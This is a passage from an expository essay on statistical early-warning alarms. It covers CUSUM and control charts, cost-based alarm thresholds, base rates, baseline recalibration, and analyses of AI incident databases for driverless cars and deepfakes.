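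Epidemics should be a better case, because the threshold is well understood. An outbreak can grow once each infected person infects more than one other on average. Below that point, small clusters of cases die out more slowly as the average approaches one. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies of such signs, and 36 found significant slowing down before an outbreak began or ended.

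That near-perfect count is less impressive than it sounds, partly because 21 of the 37 studies used simulated data. It also leaves out how often the sign appears when no transition follows, a problem Boettiger and Hastings warn about. The indicators caught between 3% and 100% of outbreaks, with lead times from 10 days to 68 months, so a health ministry could not tell from the average study what to expect.

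Some results are encouraging. According to the review, Brett and colleagues used machine learning to find the best weighted combination of indicators, which predicted the return of diseases such as mumps and whooping cough with AUCs of 0.7 to 0.85 and lead times of six months to four years. Another combination anticipated two of three COVID-19 waves in the United Kingdom, but with a lead time that ranged from 0 to 48 days.

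Delecroix and colleagues conclude that the method may help when cases are counted often enough and risk changes gradually, for instance as a pathogen slowly evolves to escape immunity. The successful experiments had similar conditions. Many of the emergencies in which a warning would be most valuable, such as the arrival of a new, highly infectious strain from abroad, do not meet these conditions.

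### What a monitor can claim about a one-off system

A country has only one banking system, so anyone monitoring it has no control for comparison. They can still argue from how the system works that a threshold is plausible. They can also test whether the indicators would detect one by simulating records as long as the real one, with and without an approaching threshold, and checking whether the indicators differ. But they can't show that the indicators predict collapse without comparable systems, some that collapsed and some that survived. A rising indicator therefore doesn't justify giving a date or a probability for collapse.

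A warning sign may justify the weaker claim that the system now recovers from ordinary disturbances more slowly than it used to. O'Brien and colleagues recommend monitoring stability for its own sake, because managers should want to know about any unexpected loss of it, whether or not a critical transition is possible. Proverbio and colleagues rejected the weaker claim for their beehives because every colony becomes more fragile towards winter, and a beekeeper needs to know which ones will die. This objection matters less when there is only one system to monitor, since nobody has to choose which one to help, but normal seasonal weakness could still cause a false alarm.

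A monitor can test the weaker claim, that the indicators track recovery time, without waiting for a collapse. If the indicators imply that a hospital's recovery time has doubled from two weeks to four, the next moderate disruption should take about twice as long to clear as a similar one did before. If it clears in two weeks, the indicators were probably responding to something else, such as longer-lasting disturbances or a change in how staff recorded the data.

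The monitor should also choose the indicator, window and alarm level in advance, and record every alarm, including those not followed by a crisis. Otherwise people will tend to remember mainly the warnings that came before a crisis, which repeats the prosecutor's fallacy within a single system. The record should also include simple measures such as the backlog or cash reserves, because in the hives, falling mean temperature did at least as well as the more sophisticated indicators and is much easier to explain to whoever has to act on it.

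## Choosing the level at which an alarm sounds

Choosing an alarm level means trading false alarms against misses and late warnings. How an alarm uses its readings also matters, because two alarms with similar false-alarm rates can take very different times to detect the same change.

### Detecting a small lasting change

Suppose a team calculates each week the average number of days it took to close a report. The figure is normally 10 days, with a standard deviation of 2. After an experienced member leaves, it averages 12. One 12-day week would not be unusual, but a permanent rise of this size leaves about a fifth more reports open at any time.

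The simplest control chart, also called a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from normal. For this team, that means a week above 16 days or below 4. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds up small excesses instead:

C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

z is how many standard deviations a reading is above the normal level, so a weekly reading of 12 days has z = 1. The team subtracts an allowance, k, so that ordinary fluctuations don't build up, and it sounds the alarm when C exceeds h. In the invented series below, k is 0.5, h is 5, and the experienced member leaves after week 2.

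| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.4 | −0.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

In week 1, 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 is negative, so C stays at zero. In week 5, it rises from 0.7 to 0.7 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 2.1. The alarm sounds in week 12, ten weeks after the change. No reading comes near three standard deviations, so the control chart gives no alarm.

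Ten weeks is typical. JMP, a maker of statistics software, gives the average number of readings before each method raises an alarm, using the same k and h:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (every alarm is false) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

A normally distributed reading falls more than three standard deviations from the mean 0.27% of the time, so control limits set there give a false alarm about once every 370 readings (1/0.0027). After the mean shifts by one standard deviation, the chance rises to 2.28%, and the chart takes about 44 readings on average to sound an alarm (1/0.0228). With an allowance of 0.5, the same shift raises the cumulative sum C by an average of 0.5 per reading, so C reaches 5 after about ten readings.

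The cumulative sum therefore detects the small shift about four times as fast, with slightly fewer false alarms. It loses this advantage for large shifts, because a single reading is enough to detect them. An organisation worried about both small and large shifts could run the two methods together, but it would get more false alarms.

The time to a false alarm varies widely around these averages. With weekly readings, the control chart's average of 370 readings is about seven years, but there is a one-in-ten chance that the first false alarm will come within 39 weeks. Times for the cumulative sum vary similarly, and in a simulation by SigmaXL, another software maker, the median time to a false alarm was 255 readings. An early false alarm is therefore poor evidence that the team has chosen the wrong level.

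The figures also assume that each reading is independent of the last. If bad weeks come in runs, the cumulative sum adds up the runs and gives false alarms more often. Readings from overlapping windows have the same effect, so anyone who uses them should set h from surrogate data, as with Kendall's tau.

Neither method shows whether a critical threshold is near, only that reports now take longer to close.

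### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The software maker SAS lists three ways to choose h and k: from the average times to an alarm, the probabilities of error, or the costs. Only the costs give a reason to prefer one balance of errors to another.

Let p be the probability of danger, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the team warns, its expected cost from error is (1 − p)F, because the warning is false with probability 1 − p. If it doesn't warn, the expected cost is pM. Warning is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

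p > F/(F + M)

Suppose a team wastes 20 hours if it brings in temporary help unnecessarily, and loses 180 hours if it fails to bring in help when it needs it. The team should act when the probability of danger exceeds 20/(20 + 180), or 10%. The threshold would be 50% if both mistakes lost the same number of hours, and 1% if a miss lost 99 times as many hours as a false alarm.

M has to be the harm that a warning would prevent, minus the cost of responding. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of how to turn warning signs into usable forecasts, divides the time after a warning into the time people need to reach a decision and the time before their action takes effect. If the two together exceed the lead time, a measure meant to prevent the transition will usually fail. A team that gets four days' warning but needs two weeks to find help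 gains little from the warning, and a higher detection rate wouldn't change that. Preparing to live with the breakdown may still be worthwhile, because it can reduce the damage after the breakdown has begun.

If a response has no downside, F is zero and the team should act whatever the probability. Du Plessis and colleagues likewise write that an action with only benefits needs no early warning. An alarm is useful when a response is too burdensome to keep up permanently but quick enough to help once the alarm sounds.

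The probability also needs a time limit. A prediction that a system will collapse at an unspecified date can never turn out false, so Du Plessis and colleagues recommend forecasts over a fixed period, such as the next six months. People can then count the errors and estimate the costs over that period.

For accumulating harm, p must be the probability of harm across the whole series of decisions. Suppose a hundred deployments of a system each carry an independent 0.05% risk of serious harm, and the cost rule sets the alarm level at 1%. No single deployment would reach the alarm level, but the combined risk is about 4.9%. If the formula is applied to each deployment separately, it misses this accumulated risk, which is the same problem Vredenburgh found in the precautionary principle.

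### Why most warnings of a rare danger are false

To calculate the probability of danger when an alarm sounds, a monitor needs to know the base rate, which is how often the danger occurs, as well as how often the alarm sounds in dangerous and safe periods. Suppose that 1% of months are dangerous, and that an alarm sounds in 90% of dangerous months and 10% of safe ones. Over 1,000 months, it would sound in 9 of the 10 dangerous months and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so only 9 of its 108 warnings, about 8%, would be correct.

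The alarm is still informative, because a warning raises the probability of danger from 1% to 8% and the absence of a warning lowers it to about 0.1%. But when only 8% of warnings are correct, responding to one is justified only if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm. If danger occurred in one month in a thousand, fewer than 1% of warnings would be correct.

An alarm set at a higher level might sound in 70% of dangerous months and only 1% of safe ones. The table compares the total loss from errors over the 1,000 months.

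| | Lower alarm level | Higher alarm level | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous months missed | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| False alarms | 99 | About 10 | 0 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 8% | 41% | No warnings |
| Total cost if M = 10F | 109F | 40F | 100F |
| Total cost if M = 100F | 199F | 310F | 1,000F |

The lower alarm level is worse than having no alarm if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but it is the best of the three options if a miss is a hundred times as bad.

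Common measures of skill don't show this reversal. Du Plessis and colleagues describe an "optimal" level as the one whose detection and false-alarm rates lie closest to perfect (100% and 0%). They also describe a score called informedness, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The lower level scores better on both measures here, regardless of how serious each kind of error is. Informedness doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is useful for comparing indicators across datasets with different shares of dangerous cases, but unsuitable for choosing an alarm level when danger is rare. Du Plessis and colleagues do say that analysts can weight the errors by seriousness, which seems necessary for a working alarm.

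A test can also overstate how well an indicator works by choosing a new alarm level for each moment. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) compares two indicators in a model of the Atlantic. One measures the saltiness of the northern ocean, and the other was designed for collapses that happen because conditions change too fast. They performed equally well at the best level for each moment, but in practice people would choose one fixed level. With a fixed level, the saltiness indicator did much worse, while the other performed almost as well as before. An organisation should therefore test an indicator at the single level it intends to use.

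The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of monitors, as it does with repeated tests. If 20 independent monitors each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of a month with no false alarms is 0.95^20, or 36%. At least one false alarm therefore occurs in 64% of months, even if nothing is wrong.

To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.26%, which would make it less sensitive. With normally distributed readings, a monitor that watches only for increases would have to raise its alarm level from 1.6 to 2.8 standard deviations above normal. Its chance of detecting a two-standard-deviation rise in a single reading would then fall from 64% to 21%.

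A team could instead keep each monitor's level at 5% and respond only when several monitors give an alarm together. Four or more out of 20 would give an alarm by chance in only 1.6% of months. This approach suits harm that affects many parts of a system slightly, but it could miss a severe problem in one part. The 1.6% figure assumes that the monitors are independent. If four of them use data from the same supplier, one recording error could trigger all four, and people might mistake the agreement for strong evidence.

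### How a warning system changes decisions

The calculations so far have treated the danger as independent of whether there is an alarm, but people may take more risk because they have one. Diekert, Heyen and colleagues examined this with a theoretical model in *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (2025).

A summary by the University of Augsburg explains the model with the example of fishing. Managers choose how much to catch without knowing where the fish stock's tipping point lies. A scientific agency observes the stock and calculates an indicator that rises as the tipping point approaches. If the indicator exceeds a trigger value, the agency sends a warning. The managers learn only whether the agency has sent a warning, and they use this to revise their beliefs and choose the next catch.

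The indicator provides information only when the system is under stress, so managers have to take some risk to learn anything from it. The model assumes that managers' actions directly determine whether the system tips, and that managers understand how the system behaves and how fast it changes. The results may not hold where tipping also depends on other causes.

Diekert and colleagues found that a warning system makes managers more cautious at first. A modest increase in the catch gives them a chance to receive a warning before they go further. If none comes, they conclude that the tipping point is probably some way off, and they take larger risks later. The overall risk of tipping can end up higher than without a warning system.

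A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a larger catch would destroy the stock. The managers would gain 10 from the larger catch if the stock survived and lose 90 if it collapsed. Without a warning system, the expected result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so they keep the smaller catch and run no risk.

If the managers now use a warning system that detects 80% of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe ones, the chance of danger when there is no warning falls from 20% to about 5%. The larger catch then has an expected gain of about 5, so the managers take it. Across all cases, they gain 3.6 on average, but the risk of collapse rises from zero to 4%, because danger is present in 20% of cases and the system misses 20% of those.

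If a collapse meant a loss of only 30, the same warning system would lower the risk of collapse instead of raising it. Without the system, the expected result of the larger catch would be 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2, so the managers would go ahead and face a 20% chance of collapse. With it, they would hold back after a warning, and the chance would fall to 4%. A warning system can therefore lead cautious people to take more risk and bold people to take less. Heyen, Diekert and colleagues (2025) similarly conclude in *Early warning systems* that the best design depends on the size of the possible damage and the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

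People can also trust an indicator too much. Suppose that in the first version, with a loss of 90, the managers believe the system detects 80% of dangerous cases when it detects only 50%. They would still go ahead whenever there was no warning. The stock would collapse 10% of the time, and their average result would be −1.8, worse than without the system. Given how poorly many indicators performed on hives and lakes, trusting them too much may be the more likely danger. The absence of a warning should reassure people only to the extent that tests have shown the system detects dangerous cases.

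According to the University of Augsburg's summary, the trigger value that brings the greatest economic benefit differs from the one that reduces risk the most, and a sensible trigger lies between them. The exact value depends on what the decision-makers care about, so the model can't determine it.

Decisions are harder still when several parties have to pay for a response. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe, without knowing exactly how much was enough. A warning that narrowed the threshold to within 10% of its value increased cooperation, but one that narrowed it to within 30% did not. Even with the narrower range, groups did not reliably contribute the $132 needed to be certain of avoiding the catastrophe. Indicators of slower recovery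 are unlikely to locate a threshold to within 10%, so agreeing on who will do what after a warning may help more than a slightly better indicator.

### The problem of a moving baseline

An alarm compares readings with a normal level, or baseline, and in AI that baseline changes often. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that organisations set and document how many false alarms and misses they will tolerate when monitoring AI systems after release. It also recommends recalibrating alarm levels and statistical baselines at set intervals, "e.g., monthly/quarterly", and after events such as model updates.

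Regular recalibration can hide a slow change completely. If an indicator rises by 0.1 standard deviations a month and the organisation resets its baseline to the current level every three months, the indicator never gets more than 0.3 standard deviations above the baseline, and an alarm set higher than that never sounds, however large the total rise.

| End of month | Rise above the original baseline | Rise above the latest baseline, just before the reset |
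|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

After a year the indicator has risen by 1.2 standard deviations, but because the baseline is reset every quarter, nobody has seen a rise of more than about 0.3. Ignoring random variation, a cumulative sum would give an alarm in month 15 if the original baseline were kept, and a control chart would give one in month 31. With quarterly resets, neither would ever give an alarm. Random variation would eventually trigger one, but even with a steady excess of 0.25 standard deviations, the cumulative sum takes 139 readings on average, which is more than eleven years of monthly data.

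Recalculating the standard deviation can hide a different warning sign. As the overloaded response team nears its threshold, the standard deviation of its load can double. If the team kept its alarm at three standard deviations but recalculated the standard deviation each quarter, the alarm would become less sensitive as the team's recovery slowed, until a swing had to be twice as large as before to trigger it.

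There are still good reasons to recalibrate. If the number of users doubles, the number of complaints may double without any change in risk per user. A new safety filter may flag twice as many conversations because it is better at finding problems. Comparing these numbers with last year's would cause false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. Without recalibration, an alarm may also become worse at detecting sudden changes, which often need the fastest response.

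A reasonable solution is to keep a fixed baseline as well. The recalibrated alarm can detect sudden changes, while a cumulative sum of deviations from the original level detects drift. The fixed baseline should use a rate, such as complaints per thousand conversations, so that growth in use isn't mistaken for growth in harm. When a filter changes, staff can run the old and new versions on the same sample of conversations to learn how to convert between their scores. If they reset the baseline after a model update, they may accept as normal a change that the update caused.

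Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging and validating every recalibration decision, though they do not mention a fixed baseline. If the log includes the size of each adjustment, an organisation that follows the guidelines may already have the information it needs to calculate the total. Four quarterly adjustments of 0.3, for example, add up to 1.2. The organisation would then only have to set an alarm level for the total.

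The period used for a fixed baseline may already have been unhealthy, in which case an indicator that stays level doesn't show that the system is healthy. After several years, the system may also have changed too much for the comparison to be useful. It would then be sensible to start a second fixed baseline and keep the old one for as long as staff can still convert between them. Someone outside the team that answers the alarms should probably approve any decision to drop the old baseline, since that team benefits most from having fewer alarms.

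In their guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues tell organisations to minimise the average time between an incident's start and its detection. They acknowledge that this time may be longer for harms that are spread out or have no clear beginning. But organisations cannot calculate the time to detection for a harm without a start date. They could instead set a limit on total drift, which they could measure.

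### Graded alarms

An organisation can respond in ways that fall between doing nothing and shutting a system down. Each possible response has its own downsides, and so its own alarm level. In this invented example for the response team, M is the additional harm that each response would prevent.

| Response | F, in hours of work | M, in hours of work | Respond when the probability of danger exceeds |
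|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a colleague to check the figures | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Bring in temporary help | 20 | 180 | 10% |
| Close the intake for a month | 200 | 300 | 40% |

The alarm that was right 8% of the time would justify checking the figures but not bringing in help. Suppose the check is an independent test that is as accurate as the alarm. It would confirm about 8 of the 9 correct warnings and 10 of the 99 false ones, so the probability of danger after a confirmed warning would be about 45%, which is enough to justify closing the intake. A check that takes little effort can therefore make an inaccurate alarm useful, as long as it doesn't rely on the same data.

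Fisheries managers set a trigger ahead of the limit they want to avoid. Plans for rising seas develop this approach further. *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise* describes adaptive plans in which a signal can prompt either a change of policy or further research. The Dutch Delta Programme monitors projected sea-level rise along with more practical measures, such as how often storm-surge barriers close and how much sand the coast needs. These practical measures are closely related to what the authorities would have to do next, so officials can act on them without agreeing on where a tipping point lies.

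Graded responses also make sense because warning signs don't show when a system will cross a tipping point. Global Tipping Points (2023) adds that scientists may only be able to confirm a crossing years or decades later. If the expected date is wrong, a measure that people can strengthen or reverse does less harm.

Graded alarms can let an organisation stay at the lowest grade indefinitely, commissioning one more study after each warning. Each grade therefore needs an action, a person responsible for it and a deadline, all decided in advance. The organisation should also decide in advance what to do if a check is inconclusive, because otherwise it will tend to carry on as before.

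### Alarm fatigue

In the example with a 1% base rate, staff would investigate 11 false alarms for every real one. People who do this for months are likely to become less careful, so each false alarm also makes them more likely to miss a real problem later.

Extra false alarms can cancel out the benefit of a more sensitive alarm if the added work leads staff to dismiss real warnings. Suppose the team lowers the alarm level so that it detects 95% of dangerous months instead of 90%, while false alarms double from 10% to 20% of safe months. If staff then dismiss one real warning in ten, they will respond to only 85.5% of dangerous months, compared with 90% if they had kept the old level and stayed attentive. A fair estimate of F has to include this effect, which is easy to overlook because it is recorded as a miss.

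Sidhu and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by priority, merging duplicates and sending each alert to the right people. They add that the rules for suppressing alerts should be open to audit, and that no rule should hide alerts in high-severity categories or new kinds of anomaly. This protects against a single serious event, but it still lets organisations suppress familiar, low-severity alerts, which may be the only kind that slowly accumulating harm produces. Merging duplicates can also hide this harm, because a system that turns 300 similar complaints into one alert removes the count that should have caused concern.

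The solution is to count every minor complaint without notifying staff of each one. The weekly total can go into a cumulative sum, with an alert to staff only when the total stays unusually high. This would reduce their workload and detect a build-up earlier than they could by reading complaints one at a time.

Adjusting the alarm level also can't catch problems that the automated monitors don't measure. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They therefore recommend combining automated detection with reports from users and researchers. Making automated alarms more sensitive to try to catch the incidents they miss might only produce more false alarms.

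Even counting false alarms is hard. If a team closes its intake after a warning and then doesn't collapse, the warning may have been false, or it may have worked. If the team counted every such warning as false, it would raise the alarm level even when the warnings were working. Staff can reduce the ambiguity by recording what they find before they act, for instance whether reports were taking longer to close. A public warning can also cause the event it predicts. Du Plessis and colleagues note that in financial systems, the expectation of a transition can cause damage long before the transition happens. If a regulator warns about a healthy bank and depositors withdraw their money in response, the bank may fail.

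### Who pays for each error

The cost rule needs a value for M, but nobody has a reliable one for an unprecedented catastrophe. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound at a probability of about one in a million. No indicator of slower recovery can distinguish a risk that small from no risk. Under the rule, people should then act whatever the indicator shows, and the question becomes whether they can sustain precautions permanently.

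The rule is more useful in reverse, for working out what an alarm level implies about the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Anyone who sets an alarm at probability p is treating a miss as (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. A level of 10% implies that a miss is nine times as bad, and a level of 50% that the two are equally bad. People who can't put a number on the harm from a catastrophe may still be able to say that nine times is far too low. Publishing the implied ratio alongside the alarm level would let them object.

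Whoever sets the alarm level may not bear all the losses from false alarms and misses. Suppose a company loses 1 unit in delayed sales from a false alarm, and a miss causes 99 units of losses, 9 to the company and 90 to the public. If everyone's losses count, a warning should go out when the probability of a disaster reaches 1%. If the company counted only its own losses, it would wait until the probability reached 10%. It could do this honestly, with a good indicator and correct arithmetic. A regulator may instead have an incentive to warn too early, since the public will blame it for a disaster but it doesn't bear the losses from an unnecessary pause.

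Du Plessis and colleagues accept that costs and benefits differ between groups, and suggest that several decision-makers may need a "dashboard" of warnings, each adjusted to one user's costs and the time that user needs to act. This works well when each group can protect itself, as when a hospital and a school prepare separately for the same flood. It works less well when one organisation controls the only effective response, because lowering the public's alarm level would then achieve nothing unless the organisation had to respond to the alarm. Otherwise, the organisation would have to bear some of the costs itself, for example through liability for the harm, or somebody who represents those at risk would have to help set the level.

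If nobody can agree on M, an organisation can start from the number of false alarms it can investigate. A team that takes weekly readings and can handle one false alarm a year could set its control chart's limits at about 2.3 standard deviations instead of 3. This would cut the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 44 weeks to about 11. The method is practical, but it still implicitly values a miss, because the number of alarms a team can investigate depends on how many people its employer has hired.

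## What AI incident records can show

An alarm needs a series of readings, and the broadest public readings of harm from AI come from two databases that compile incidents, mostly from news reports.

### Two databases built from the news

Volunteers submit news articles, legal filings and social media posts to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each event is an alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news platform into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and everything else. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also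 held 5,312 hazards.

The OECD total is larger partly because the monitor can count one event several times. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart may become separate incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates but depends on a small group, since 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its submissions. If the most active contributors submitted less, the count could fall even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

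An event reaches either database only if it passes six filters. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. The losses at each filter compound. If a dramatic accident had a 90% chance of passing each filter and a slow, diffuse harm had a 50% chance, about 53% of the accidents would end up in the database, but only 1.6% of the slow harms. Even if the two were equally common, the database would list 34 accidents for every slow harm.

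Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. Such harms are central to the accumulative hypothesis, and they are the ones these databases are most likely to miss.

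### Three reasons for a rising count

The number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = harms per use × amount of use × share of harms recorded

Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held. In the invented example below, a database lists 20 incidents one year and 60 the next, and any of four histories could explain the increase.

| | Harms per million uses | Uses | Total harms | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
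|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 10 million | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Second year, if each use became more harmful | 300 | 10 million | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Second year, if use grew | 100 | 30 million | 3,000 | 2% | 60 |
| Second year, if people reported more | 100 | 10 million | 1,000 | 6% | 60 |
| Second year, if all three changed | 50 | 30 million | 1,500 | 4% | 60 |

In the last row, the count triples and the total harm rises by half, although each use has become half as harmful. Somebody deciding whether to use the system needs to know the harm per use. For accumulating harm, the total matters more, because the load on a society depends on how many new disruptions arrive, not on how much use produced them. Dividing by exposure is therefore the right way to judge whether a technology is getting safer, but it can make a growing load look like an improvement.

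### Six phases borrowed from disease surveillance

Public-health agencies have long worked with counts that depend on how many people take a test and how quickly clinics report. Abraham, Chen and colleagues adapted these agencies' methods to AI in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026). They try to identify which of six phases a type of harm is in, rather than estimate an exact risk.

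| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, which doesn't prove there was none |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and show no sustained growth |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm |
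| Rare and mitigated | Controls work, and incidents are infrequent and minor |

The first two phases might call only for watching, while rapid expansion or an unmitigated endemic phase would justify an investigation.

Before assigning a phase, the researchers correct the counts in up to three ways. First, they adjust for delay by estimating the share of recent incidents still missing and scaling up the counts. Incidents involving driverless cars took 170 days on average to enter the record, so counts for the latest months always look too low. Second, they divide the counts by a measure of exposure. Third, they adjust for media attention, using the number of Google searches for a term such as "deepfake". They then classify each month or period by how many standard deviations the result is from its average and whether it is rising.

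### Driverless cars: a test against mandatory reports

California offers a rare chance to check this method. Companies that test driverless cars there must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. They must also report how many miles their cars drive. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with 75 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025.

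The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated (0.123) over the period they shared, which began in January 2019. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow news coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which chance could explain.

The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa divides this improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

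This comparison makes the database look slightly worse than it is. In 46 of the 85 months that the paper counts (January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74 months), the database had no incident, so the method assigned "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never appeared in the state's record. In the other 39 months, the phases matched about a third of the time. The database also includes crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, so the two records would differ somewhat even if journalists covered every collision. Still, a regulator with only the database would have had a poor idea of what was happening on California's roads.

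The researchers also looked for change points, the dates when the typical monthly count shifts. The state's record had five, and only two of them also appeared in the database, February 2021 and November 2024. If change points fell at random, two exact matches would happen about 1% of the time, so the database probably reflects some large shifts.

The number of incidents recorded in a database can rise while actual incidents fall. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the database rose because the press was covering the story. Abraham and colleagues did not correct for media attention in this case, arguing that spikes in coverage are short and don't bias the record systematically, but the Cruise suspension suggests that they should have.

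Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database listed 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles. Incidents per mile declined, but not significantly (p = 0.27), so even with this correction for exposure, the data can't establish that the cars became safer. Severity ratings don't help either, because none of the 75 incidents has the highest rating, even though the list includes fatal crashes.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide the phase, using the formula only as an aid. To illustrate, they read the entries themselves, excluded those involving Teslas or other states, and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's first in June 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. Their approach is sensible, but it is weak evidence that a panel of experts would succeed, because they didn't convene one and they already knew the industry's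 history. They also acknowledge that the turning points mark changes in the number of cars on the road, not in how dangerous each car was.

### Deepfakes: a rise without a spike

No official record exists for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or voices. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. For each month, they calculated how many incidents to expect:

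log(expected incidents) = a + b × time + c × time² + d × search interest + log(exposure)

The signal they monitored is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to expected incidents, so it is positive when there are more incidents than the model predicts. They put the main break in March 2022. Over the following 43 months, the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline. They had set the alarm level for an outbreak at 2 standard deviations, and they report that the signal did not cross it in any month.

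An alarm built for spikes can miss a lasting shift of 0.43 standard deviations for years, even though the shift adds up to about 18 standard deviations over 43 months. A cumulative sum with a small enough allowance would have detected it. Averaging can also hide spikes. The researchers assign each period a phase based on its average, so one terrible month in a long period wouldn't change the phase.

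The corrections may have done more than the alarm level to keep the signal low. The database gained 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month before March 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards, more than twenty times as many. At the earlier rate, chance alone would produce three or more incidents in fewer than one month in 200, so even a simple alarm based on the unadjusted count would have gone off during the 2023 surge. The adjusted signal stayed low because the formula for expected incidents includes a curve over time, so the expected number rose as deepfakes became more common. This is the moving baseline problem again, but it is harder to notice inside a statistical model.

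The model also drew that curve using data from the whole period. Someone monitoring in the spring of 2022 would not have had the later data, so an analyst can find the March 2022 break afterwards, but it does not show when a warning would have come.

### Can GitHub stars measure exposure?

Nobody knows how many people make deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues instead counted the stars that eight deepfake programs had received on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for software that falls out of use.

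A GitHub star is a kind of bookmark, and it doesn't show that the person ever ran the program. Somebody who makes a deepfake with a commercial app or website may never visit GitHub, and one person who stars a program could produce thousands of videos with it. The researchers treat stars only as a sign of how available the tools are, which is reasonable, but availability and use can grow at very different speeds.

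Another difficulty is that the researchers rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100, so exposure in the model can never differ by more than a factor of ten between any two months. They chose that limit to make the index easier to interpret, and nothing about deepfakes justifies it.

To test the measure, they repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, and found a lasting rise each time. This offers limited reassurance, because the model's fitted curve over time compensates for any smooth error in the exposure measure. If real use grew twice as fast each year as the stars imply, the curve would be steeper and the expected number of incidents would be exactly the same. The signal is therefore insensitive to such errors, and also to a smooth rise in harm per use, which is what a monitor of slow harm would most want to detect.

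The estimated date of the break is less stable than the finding that a break occurred. With half-lives of 6 and 12 months, the date moved to February 2022. With the 24-month half-life used in the main analysis, the check gave September 2021 instead of March 2022. Dividing the data more finely split the rise into two steps, in October 2021 and January 2023. Any claim that a particular software release caused the break would need a firmer date.

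From February to September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the study period, but the same finer division put the adjusted signal only 0.05 standard deviations above average. Under the six-phase rules, that counts as "rare and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues leave open whether risk had returned to normal or the exposure measure had grown faster than the incidents. The monthly count is a better measure of the total load than the phase label.

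The study also has little evidence on what reduces deepfakes. It attributes a large and significant drop in incidents to a change in TikTok's policy in August 2020, based on the three months before and after. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, three months would contain fewer than one incident on average, so one or two incidents could have produced the result.

### Asking a precise question, and being allowed not to answer

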